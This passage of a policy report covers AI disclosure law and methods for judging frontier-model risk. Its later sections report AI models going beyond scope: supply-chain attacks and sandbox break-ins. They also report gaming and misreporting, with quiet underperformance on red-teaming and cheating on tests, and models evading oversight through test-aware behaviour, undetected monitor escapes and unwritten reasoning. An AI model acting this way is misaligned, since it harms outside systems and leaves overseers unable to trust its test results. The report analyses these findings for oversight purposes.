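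The department had proposed cutting 34 of the 60 certification criteria but cut only 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still eliminated the model cards, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on December 27, 60 days after its scheduled publication on October 28, and a few provisions follow on January 1. Hospitals can still ask vendors for the facts in the model cards when they negotiate a contract, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power than a national chain.

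Lenders still have older disclosure duties. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires another notice if a credit report contributed to the refusal. These duties are the same whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, so a lender can't withhold the reasons because its model is hard to explain. But neither law requires the lender to mention AI, so a borrower may learn that her credit history was too short without learning that a model was used.

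No general federal law requires employers to tell applicants that AI screened them. In 2022 and 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, published guidance on how those laws apply to hiring software. It warned, for example, that an employer could be responsible for a discriminatory tool built by a vendor. The commission took the guidance down in January 2025. The guidance was never binding, and employers still have to obey the laws it explained.

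Enforcement has changed more than the law. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice that looks neutral excludes one group more than another. When hiring software discriminates, it usually does so this way, since it can learn to favor men from past hiring records without being programmed to. Applicants can still sue on their own, but they first have to find out that the software may have discriminated against them.

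### What the states require

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating and to assess those systems every year. xAI challenged the law, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

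On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's AI Act. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law eliminates the duty to prevent discrimination, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that it drops the yearly assessments. The new law is mostly about notices and records. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

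Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although xAI's lawsuit could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date and scheduled a hearing on them for October 26 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come out. It also objected that the attorney general had offered only a nonbinding promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

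Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, and ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for overseeing employers, landlords, lenders and schools across the state. It assumed the attorney general's office would need an extra 0.4 of an employee, or two days of work a week.

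California's privacy regulations will also require notices about automated decisions from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law. California's notice is more detailed and must explain how to opt out, but the rules cover only systems that make a decision without human involvement. A California employer can therefore avoid them by having a person review the system's output along with other relevant information, provided that person understands the output and has the power to change the decision. Colorado's law can apply even when a score only helps a recruiter decide.

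Some states also collect information about job losses linked to AI. In Connecticut, employers that give notice of mass layoffs must tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI. The requirement took effect on October 1, 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. New York has asked about automation on its layoff form since March 2025. Most layoffs have several causes, so an employer that would rather not mention AI can usually point to falling sales or a reorganization.

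According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, would require employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor", estimate the share of job losses AI caused, and describe any retraining they had offered.

| Instrument | Legal force | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI inventories | Statute, binding on agencies | In force |
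| Budget office memo of March 2024 | Binding on agencies | Replaced in April 2025 |
| Budget office memo of April 2025 | Binding on agencies | In force |
| Model cards for health software | Regulation, for certified products | Repeal is final and takes effect within weeks |
| Notices to people refused credit | Statute and regulation | In force |
| Federal guidance on hiring software | Guidance only | Withdrawn in January 2025 |
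| California training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Statute | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut layoff notices | Statute | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Statute | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| California rules on automated decisions | Regulation | In force from January 1, 2027 |

### Training data and the three fallacies

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Unlike SB 53, the law has no threshold for computing power or revenue.

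*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AB 2013 to illustrate three fallacies in data transparency rules. The first is the "specification gap", in which a rule asks for information that can't achieve the rule's purpose. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether Google trained a model on her book. Google's summary says its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", which is probably true but doesn't help her. She would need to submit the title and get a yes or no, and no law examined in the paper requires that.

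The specification gap matters for discrimination too. Lawmakers often ask about training data because they want fair models, but Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model. A developer can make up for unrepresentative data by giving underrepresented groups more weight during training, and bad design choices can make a model unfair even when its data is representative. Testing a hiring tool is a much better way to find out whether it discriminates than asking about its training data.

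The second fallacy they identify is the enforcement gap, which they illustrate with the nutrition label, the inspiration for many AI disclosure proposals. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content. Yet the agency stopped random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

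AB 2013 is weaker still, because it names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general would probably have to use the Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, whereas fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue. A candid summary can also give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, so a developer might reasonably decide that risking a small fine is cheaper than disclosing.

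Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. After food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting sesame than for omitting it. This left people with allergies fewer foods to choose from. AI developers could similarly list thousands of data sources, or write that they may use almost anything. Customers also can't punish a bad practice if every good model depends on it.

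A disclosure rule can have a duty, a deadline and a penalty and still achieve very little. Shen and colleagues recommend giving each disclosure a clear purpose, requiring a standard format, and putting a well-funded agency in charge. They also recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. That is good advice, and the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex supports it, since one small group used a technical document that few customers would ever read.

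The first AB 2013 summaries give readers little useful information. OpenAI's and Google's are short and general, and Google's covers all of its generative AI services at once. Anthropic's has the most detail, but Shen and colleagues think even that one is too vague to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it destroys trade secrets and gives competitors "a roadmap". That argument is hard to believe when other large developers have tried to comply by disclosing so little, but it would be stronger if the state began demanding more.

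### A frontier model that screens job applicants

Suppose a frontier developer sells access to a general-purpose model. A software company uses the model to build a hiring tool that scores résumés from 0 to 100. In January 2027, a retailer with stores in several states uses the tool and rejects a 55-year-old applicant who scored 41.

If she applied for a job in Colorado, the retailer must tell her that it uses such a tool, though a prominent link on the application page is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. It must also explain how she can find out the tool's name, its developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used.

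She can then have factual errors corrected. If the tool recorded 3 years of experience instead of 13, the retailer must give her a way to fix that, but she has no right to have the score itself corrected. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also have required the retailer to state its main reasons specifically and, if the score was one of them, to reveal the score. The state has since revised the draft, and Crenshaw argues that parts of the new version still go further than the statute.

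The software company must explain to the retailer the tool's intended uses, its known risks and limits, the categories of data used to train it, and how a person should review its output. It does not owe this information to the applicant.

The frontier developer probably has no duties under the Colorado law unless it markets, configures or sells the model for decisions like hiring. This is a serious gap, because much of what the tool has learned about people and jobs comes from the underlying model. The software company has to describe the training data only "to the extent known", and it may know very little. Under the August draft, companies that build on other firms' language models are to obtain and pass on the original developer's documents, but they can't do so if nobody had to write them. The retailer would be left with the public summary required by AB 2013, in which the developer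 might say only that the data included publicly available information.

A retailer's recruiter might skip the hiring tool and paste résumés into an ordinary chatbot. SB 26-189 excludes chatbots that nobody markets or intends for hiring decisions, if their terms of use forbid using them that way. Here the recruiter clearly intends that use, so the retailer probably still has to notify the applicant. But the chatbot's developer would not have to give the retailer any documents, and the retailer might not know that its recruiter was using the chatbot.

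In a state without such a law, the retailer can send a one-line rejection that doesn't mention AI. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would require the retailer to give the applicant a copy of any outside background report before rejecting her because of it, but whether an AI vendor's score counts as such a report is disputed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2024 that treated some of these scores as covered, but withdrew it in May 2025.

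Federal law still forbids the retailer from rejecting her because of her age, and a lawsuit could force the companies to reveal how the tool works. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its hiring platform. In May 2025, a judge let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. But Mobley knew which company's software the employers were using, and an applicant who doesn't know AI was involved has much less reason to suspect it of discrimination.

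Even in Colorado, a rejected job applicant wouldn't learn whether the hiring tool treats older people worse. Suppose the tool passes 30% of applicants under 40 and 15% of those over 40. The employer could send every rejected applicant an accurate letter, and none of those applicants could see the pattern. The yearly assessments in Colorado's repealed law were meant to make companies look for such patterns. New York City has required employers to publish the results of a yearly bias audit since 2023, but those audits compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, not by age.

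## Assessing frontier risk without compelled information

People outside an AI company have to make decisions about its models. A hospital has to decide whether to give an AI agent access to its network, and an insurer has to set a premium for a company that uses one. Neither can subpoena the developer, so they rely on what companies, governments and independent testers choose to publish.

### A method for outside analysts

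An analyst can work through four steps:

1. State the risk question. "Is GPT-6 Astra safe?" is too vague to answer. "How often would GPT-6 Astra attack a system outside its task if a customer used it with the normal safeguards?" has an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. A good question names the model, the setting and the harm.
2. List the available evidence, counting each original source once. Ten news articles about the same system card are one piece of evidence.
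3. Ask who chose to release each item and what they left out. A company could run 20 tests and publish the 12 that went well. Bad news that a company publishes about itself usually deserves more weight than good news, because the company had a reason to keep it quiet.
4. Give a range instead of a single number, and write down which findings would change it.

It helps to split a question about harm into parts. Can the model do the harmful thing? Does it try? Would the safeguards stop it? Suppose a model tries to break into outside systems in 10% of runs, has the skill to succeed in half of those attempts, and faces safeguards that stop 95% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The share of runs that end in a break-in is:

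0.10 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Testers usually publish only one of these numbers. A reader who mistook a headline figure of "10%" for the rate of real break-ins would be wrong by a factor of 40.

### What company risk reports can show

Some developers publish long arguments that their models are acceptably safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case as a series of numbered claims. On misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it were wrong.

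Readers can challenge this argument claim by claim, which they can't do with a bare statement that a model is safe. They can also see where Anthropic is least confident. It considers catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. This limitation is serious because Anthropic thinks severe misalignment is unlikely partly on the grounds that its own tests found none.

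Risk reports can cover models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report discusses two internal models, one of them "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic also admitted to mistakes, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and this admission is more informative than most of the reassurances around it.

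As with system cards, outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind a risk report. A claim that risk is "low" is also hard to disprove. Transparency scores and safety grades don't solve this, because they measure a company's openness or practices rather than the risk from a particular model.

### The conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, tests many American models before release. It publishes more of its findings than CAISI does, so Americans often have to get government evidence about American models from Britain.

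AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would attack targets outside the hacking exercises it was given. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the entire environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real computer. AISI also turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

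In simulations run by the UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The older GPT-5.5 never did so, though AISI ran fewer tests on it.

OpenAI had reported almost the opposite. It built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized targets. OpenAI found that, without its product safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. It also ran a separate simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol.

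Both sets of results could be correct. When AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke them fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If wording matters that much, two competent testers could rank the same models differently just by describing the limits differently. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on situations like the break-in, in which case the company's test would mainly measure how well it had fixed one known problem.

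The number of runs matters too. With 4 attacks in 49 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Even if a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, its true rate of bad behavior could, as a rule of thumb, be as high as about 3 divided by n. A hundred clean runs therefore can't rule out a rate of 3%, which would be alarming in a product that people use millions of times a day.

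Who published each result also matters. OpenAI published its 0% figure on the page announcing its new product. AISI had no product to sell, but it designed its scenarios to look for this behavior, so its 29.2% figure doesn't estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. AISI's test is the better guide for a company that plans to use Astra for security work, while OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks is closer to what most programmers would ask the model to do.

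AISI acknowledged that Astra may have acted differently because it recognized the simulation, but the bad results still have some value as evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that often justified its attacks by reasoning that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior is harder to interpret, since a model might behave well only because it suspects a test.

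AISI can publish such findings only if it has a model to test. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had skipped British testing, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The lack of a British result for that model is therefore not evidence that it is safe or unsafe.

### Testing models after release

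Independent researchers can test a released model without special access. They have the most freedom with models whose weights are public, since they can remove the safeguards and other researchers can repeat the work. With a closed model, they usually have to test the version that customers get, with its safeguards in place.

These tests are best at showing what a model can do. AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models in hacking ability. AISI also found that two other recent models with public weights performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. That gap gives officials a rough idea of how long they have before a dangerous ability in a closed model appears in one that anyone can download.

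*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes tests of the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that another model, Sol, had missed. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the hardest category.

A model that fails a challenge in testing may still be able to solve it. Testers usually cap how much computing power an agent can use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes the agent's measured capability. Models also sometimes do worse than they could. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

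Scores can also be too high. AISI examined five frontier models for cheating and found that all of them used shortcuts or forbidden actions in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Testers who don't read the logs may credit a model with a skill when it only found a way around the problem.

### Companies' reviews of their own logs

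Tests show how a model behaves in situations that someone thought to create. Logs can reveal behavior that nobody expected, but usually only the company can search them.

Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 test logs. It searched hurriedly, using an AI agent that missed a set of logs. In August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in the missed set.

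Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million logs. The first stage flagged 9.2 million logs, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged logs, identified the same four cases and found no others as severe.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's logs contain few similar break-ins, but it depends on an AI model recognizing them. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which would have missed the worst of the four cases. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitors classified its actions as harmless. The wider search did find that case, but outsiders can't tell whether it made other mistakes.

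The company also changed its explanation. In July, it described the cases as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of an exercise. After a fuller study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. An analyst should trust the basic facts in a company's first disclosure more than the explanation it gives for them.

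The four cases also leave out one from AISI's own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs of one hacking challenge. The other models AISI tested did so in one of 79 runs. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access.

These sources give wildly different rates for Anthropic's models:

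| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Runs involved in the four break-ins, among all the logs Anthropic searched | 7 in 481 million |
| Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions in AISI's challenge | 9 in 43, or 21% |
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in Anthropic's later simulation of a misconfigured test | About 80% |

Each of these rates reflects the conditions under which it was measured, and none is the model's overall rate. Most of the 481 million logs came from tasks in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible, and many came from other models. Anthropic built the simulation to reproduce the failure, and the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. The rate in AISI's challenge is the most useful for predicting what Mythos 5 would do in a hacking test with open internet access, but a bank could learn almost nothing from it about using the model to summarize contracts.

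### Incident databases

Several organizations maintain public databases of reported harm from AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that relies on press coverage and uses AI to write summaries. One entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), covers an ordinary product launch. According to the entry, nobody had reported any harm from the launch, which was included because the model might cause harm in the future.

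Including such hazards is reasonable, but it means the number of entries isn't a count of accidents. If entries doubled in a year, AI might have become more dangerous, or journalists might have written more about it. A database of news reports also can't include an incident that no journalist has reported. A search in August would have missed the May hijacking of the German website, because Reuters didn't report it until September.

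Databases are most useful for finding cases to investigate, and an analyst should then look for the original report. Neither databases nor incident reports can show how often models fail without a measure of how much people use the models.

### What a company's silence means

A company that has disclosed no incidents might have had none, failed to notice one, or kept quiet about one. An analyst can use a simple calculation to estimate how strongly the lack of disclosures suggests that no incidents occurred.

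Imagine 100 firms, 30 of which have had a containment failure, in which a model got out of the environment that was supposed to hold it. If 40% of those firms disclose it voluntarily, 12 speak up and 18 stay silent. The other 70 firms have nothing to disclose, so 88 are silent in total. The chance that a silent firm has had a failure is:

18 ÷ 88 ≈ 20%

Before considering the silence, an analyst would have put the chance at 30%, so voluntary silence is only slightly reassuring. Now suppose a rule raises the disclosure rate to 95%. On average, 28.5 firms report a failure and 1.5 hide one or miss it:

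1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 70) ≈ 2%

More generally, if f is the share of firms that have had a failure and d is the share of those that disclose it, the chance that a silent firm has had one is:

f × (1 − d) ÷ [f × (1 − d) + (1 − f)]

These figures are only illustrative, so it's worth seeing how the answer changes with other assumptions:

| Share of firms with a failure | 10% disclose | 40% disclose | 70% disclose | 95% disclose |
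|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 28% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 60% | 57% | 47% | 31% | 7% |
| 80% | 78% | 71% | 55% | 17% |

For the largest developers, a starting estimate of 30% is probably too low. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed cases, and their failures may be connected. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The Next Web had earlier connected three breaches at three laboratories to one vendor, according to its article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a firm that has disclosed nothing had also used that vendor, an analyst might start from 80%. At a 40% disclosure rate, the firm's silence would lower that estimate only to 71%.

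There is little evidence about the true disclosure rate. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it reported to California, or about a third. But that is the share of incidents disclosed at one firm, whereas the formula uses the share of affected firms that disclose anything. A firm with dozens of incidents is more likely to disclose at least one. Outsiders sometimes disclose incidents too. On August 4, two independent testing organizations, including AISI, reported further cases involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

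Disclosure also depends on detection, because a firm can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. If firms detect only half of their failures and a rule makes them report 95% of what they detect, the effective disclosure rate is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. The chance that a silent firm has had a failure would then be 18%, only slightly lower than under voluntary disclosure. If firms detected 90% of their failures, the chance would fall to about 6%.

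### An assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is available to everyone, while organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

An analyst could start with the specific situation in which the earlier Mythos 5 failed. If a testing firm gave Mythos 5.2 a difficult hacking exercise, turned off the cyber safeguards and accidentally left the internet connected, in what share of runs would the model act against a real outside system?

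The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic, which rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low. When Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

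Anthropic designed and ran this test and published the results. Its decision to publish the 39% for Mythos 5 suggests it wasn't trying to hide bad results, but the large improvement also helps it sell the new model. METR (2026), an outside evaluation, assessed the model before release using access to it and information from Anthropic. It found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to verify, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR wasn't paid. Anthropic could edit the text, though METR approved the final version. METR assessed the model's research ability, so its findings don't show whether the model would stay within the limits of a test.

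The biggest problem with the 3.1% figure is that Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one British test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will make it look safer than it is.

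A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let p be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, a the rate of bad behavior in those runs, and u the rate in the others. Then:

observed rate = p × a + (1 − p) × u

Suppose Mythos 5.2 was suspicious in 96% of Anthropic's sandbox runs too. At one extreme, it behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, so all of its bad behavior came from the other 4% of runs:

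u = 3.1% ÷ 0.04 ≈ 78%

At the other extreme, u is zero and all of the bad behavior came from runs in which the model suspected a test. A result of 3.1% is therefore consistent with almost any rate from 0% to 78% when the model doesn't suspect one. A rate near 78% would be surprising, but the test can't rule it out because it would contain so few runs without suspicion.

The upper limit depends heavily on p, how often the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic has a different measure, based on examining the model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this measure connected test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. With p at 43%, the upper limit falls to about 5% (3.1% ÷ 0.57). Neither 43% nor 96% comes from the sandbox test itself, and considering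 that a situation might be a test is much weaker than acting on that belief.

Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic simulated the worst Mythos 5 break-in, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may take more risks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the tests. The LessWrong critique of the Mythos 5.2 system card fairly objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of suspicion's effect on behavior, which is the most important estimate missing.

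A reasonable range for the original question is 1% to 20% of runs. The lower end is a little below Anthropic's sandbox result, in case suspicion made the model bolder. The upper end is roughly the rate at which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions on the real internet in AISI's challenge. Suspicion alone would be hard to credit for a fall from 39% to 3.1%, so Mythos 5.2 is probably less reckless than Mythos 5. The true rate is therefore more likely to be in the lower half of the range.

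Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how often the model behaved badly in sandbox runs where it showed no sign of suspecting a test, and how many such runs there were. If there were 500 and the rate was still about 3%, the upper end of the range could fall to around 5%. A single confirmed break-in during ordinary use, with the safeguards on, would be a reason to raise the upper end.

Whether Mythos 5.2 could cause a catastrophe depends partly on whether anyone would catch it in time. AISI instructed models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. But the model refused to try in 64% of its test runs.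 If it refused about as often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in roughly 0.36 × 0.45, or 16%, of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

AISI told the model to escape, so its test measured ability. Anthropic's 3.1% measures how often the model crossed a boundary on its own. The two results are compatible, but together they suggest that Anthropic's "low" rating depends more on the model's good behavior than on anyone's ability to stop it.

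Monitors that also read the model's reasoning should do better, but models need to write down less of it than they used to. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any steps. The previous best was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

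Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk as low, and that rating is plausible. But the public evidence isn't enough to distinguish a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and an insurer or a government would treat those risks very differently.

### Facts only the developer holds

Developers could publish some of the missing facts without revealing much sensitive information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends disclosing five kinds of information about how well people can monitor a model through its written reasoning, including whether outsiders can read that reasoning and how faithfully it reflects what the model is doing. At least one leading developer has already disclosed each of the five, though mostly from its own tests.

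The table matches common risk questions with the best public evidence and the most useful fact that a developer could add.

| Risk question | Best available evidence | Fact only the developer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Which powerful models exist? | Release announcements, state registries and compute estimates | A full list of models in training or internal use |
| What harm could the model do? | Tests by AISI, CAISI and private firms | Its best results with safeguards off and no limit on computing power |
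| Would it go beyond its task? | AISI's simulations, compared with the company's own tests | How often it does so when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Would the safeguards stop it? | Red-team results in system cards and AISI's monitoring tests | How much activity the monitors cover and how much misconduct they miss |
| Can people trust its written reasoning? | AISI's tests of reasoning that models don't write down | Whether training rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked |
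| How much AI research can it do alone? | METR's evaluations and company risk reports | What share of the company's research it does, and how much of that people check |
| Has it already caused an incident? | Company disclosures, victims' accounts and news reports | The full number of incidents, and how many logs the company searched |

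## Whether a federal mandate would close the gaps

Anyone who wants a federal disclosure law has to defend four claims:

1. The missing information matters for safety.
2. Companies won't reliably provide it unless a law makes them.
3. The states can't obtain it or use it well enough on their own.
4. A federal rule could obtain it at an acceptable cost.

The argument fails if any of these is false. If companies already volunteered everything officials needed, for example, a law would only add paperwork.

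### Whether the information matters for safety

Disclosure has made at least one dangerous industry safer. In 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public on a government website. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these owners' mines with mines the rule didn't cover. The rule cut safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, and labor productivity fell by about 0.9%. If publishing already public information more prominently can prevent injuries, disclosing what nobody outside a company knows could plausibly prevent more.

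Officials also make worse decisions when they learn about a danger late. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, cites the June export directive against Anthropic as an example. The problem apparently surprised the government, which improvised with powers Congress had designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

But disclosure can also achieve nothing. Los Angeles County began making restaurants post hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. For years this was a favorite example of successful disclosure. Then *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) added more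 data and found no evidence that the grades reduced illness. It traced the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had hit Southern California especially hard.

The restaurant grades gave diners information that inspectors already had, and the inspectors could already close a filthy kitchen. With frontier AI, officials lack the information. A federal disclosure rule could therefore help even if customers never read the reports, as long as officials read them and can act on them.

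### Whether companies would provide it anyway

Companies tend to disclose what makes them look good. Nutrition labels were voluntary on most American food until 1994. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressing sales in New York supermarkets. The low-fat dressings had labels, while most of the high-fat ones didn't. After labels became mandatory, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Shoppers evidently hadn't worked out what a missing label meant, and people who see no incident reports from an AI developer can make the same mistake.

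Aviation is the best counterexample. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The system has collected well over a million reports, many of them about near misses that no inspector would have found.

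AI developers could use a voluntary reporting system like aviation's for near misses, since a company that fears a fine has a reason not to look for problems. But it wouldn't replace a mandate. Airlines still have to report accidents, and pilots volunteer reports partly because the law protects them when they do, a protection AI developers don't have now.

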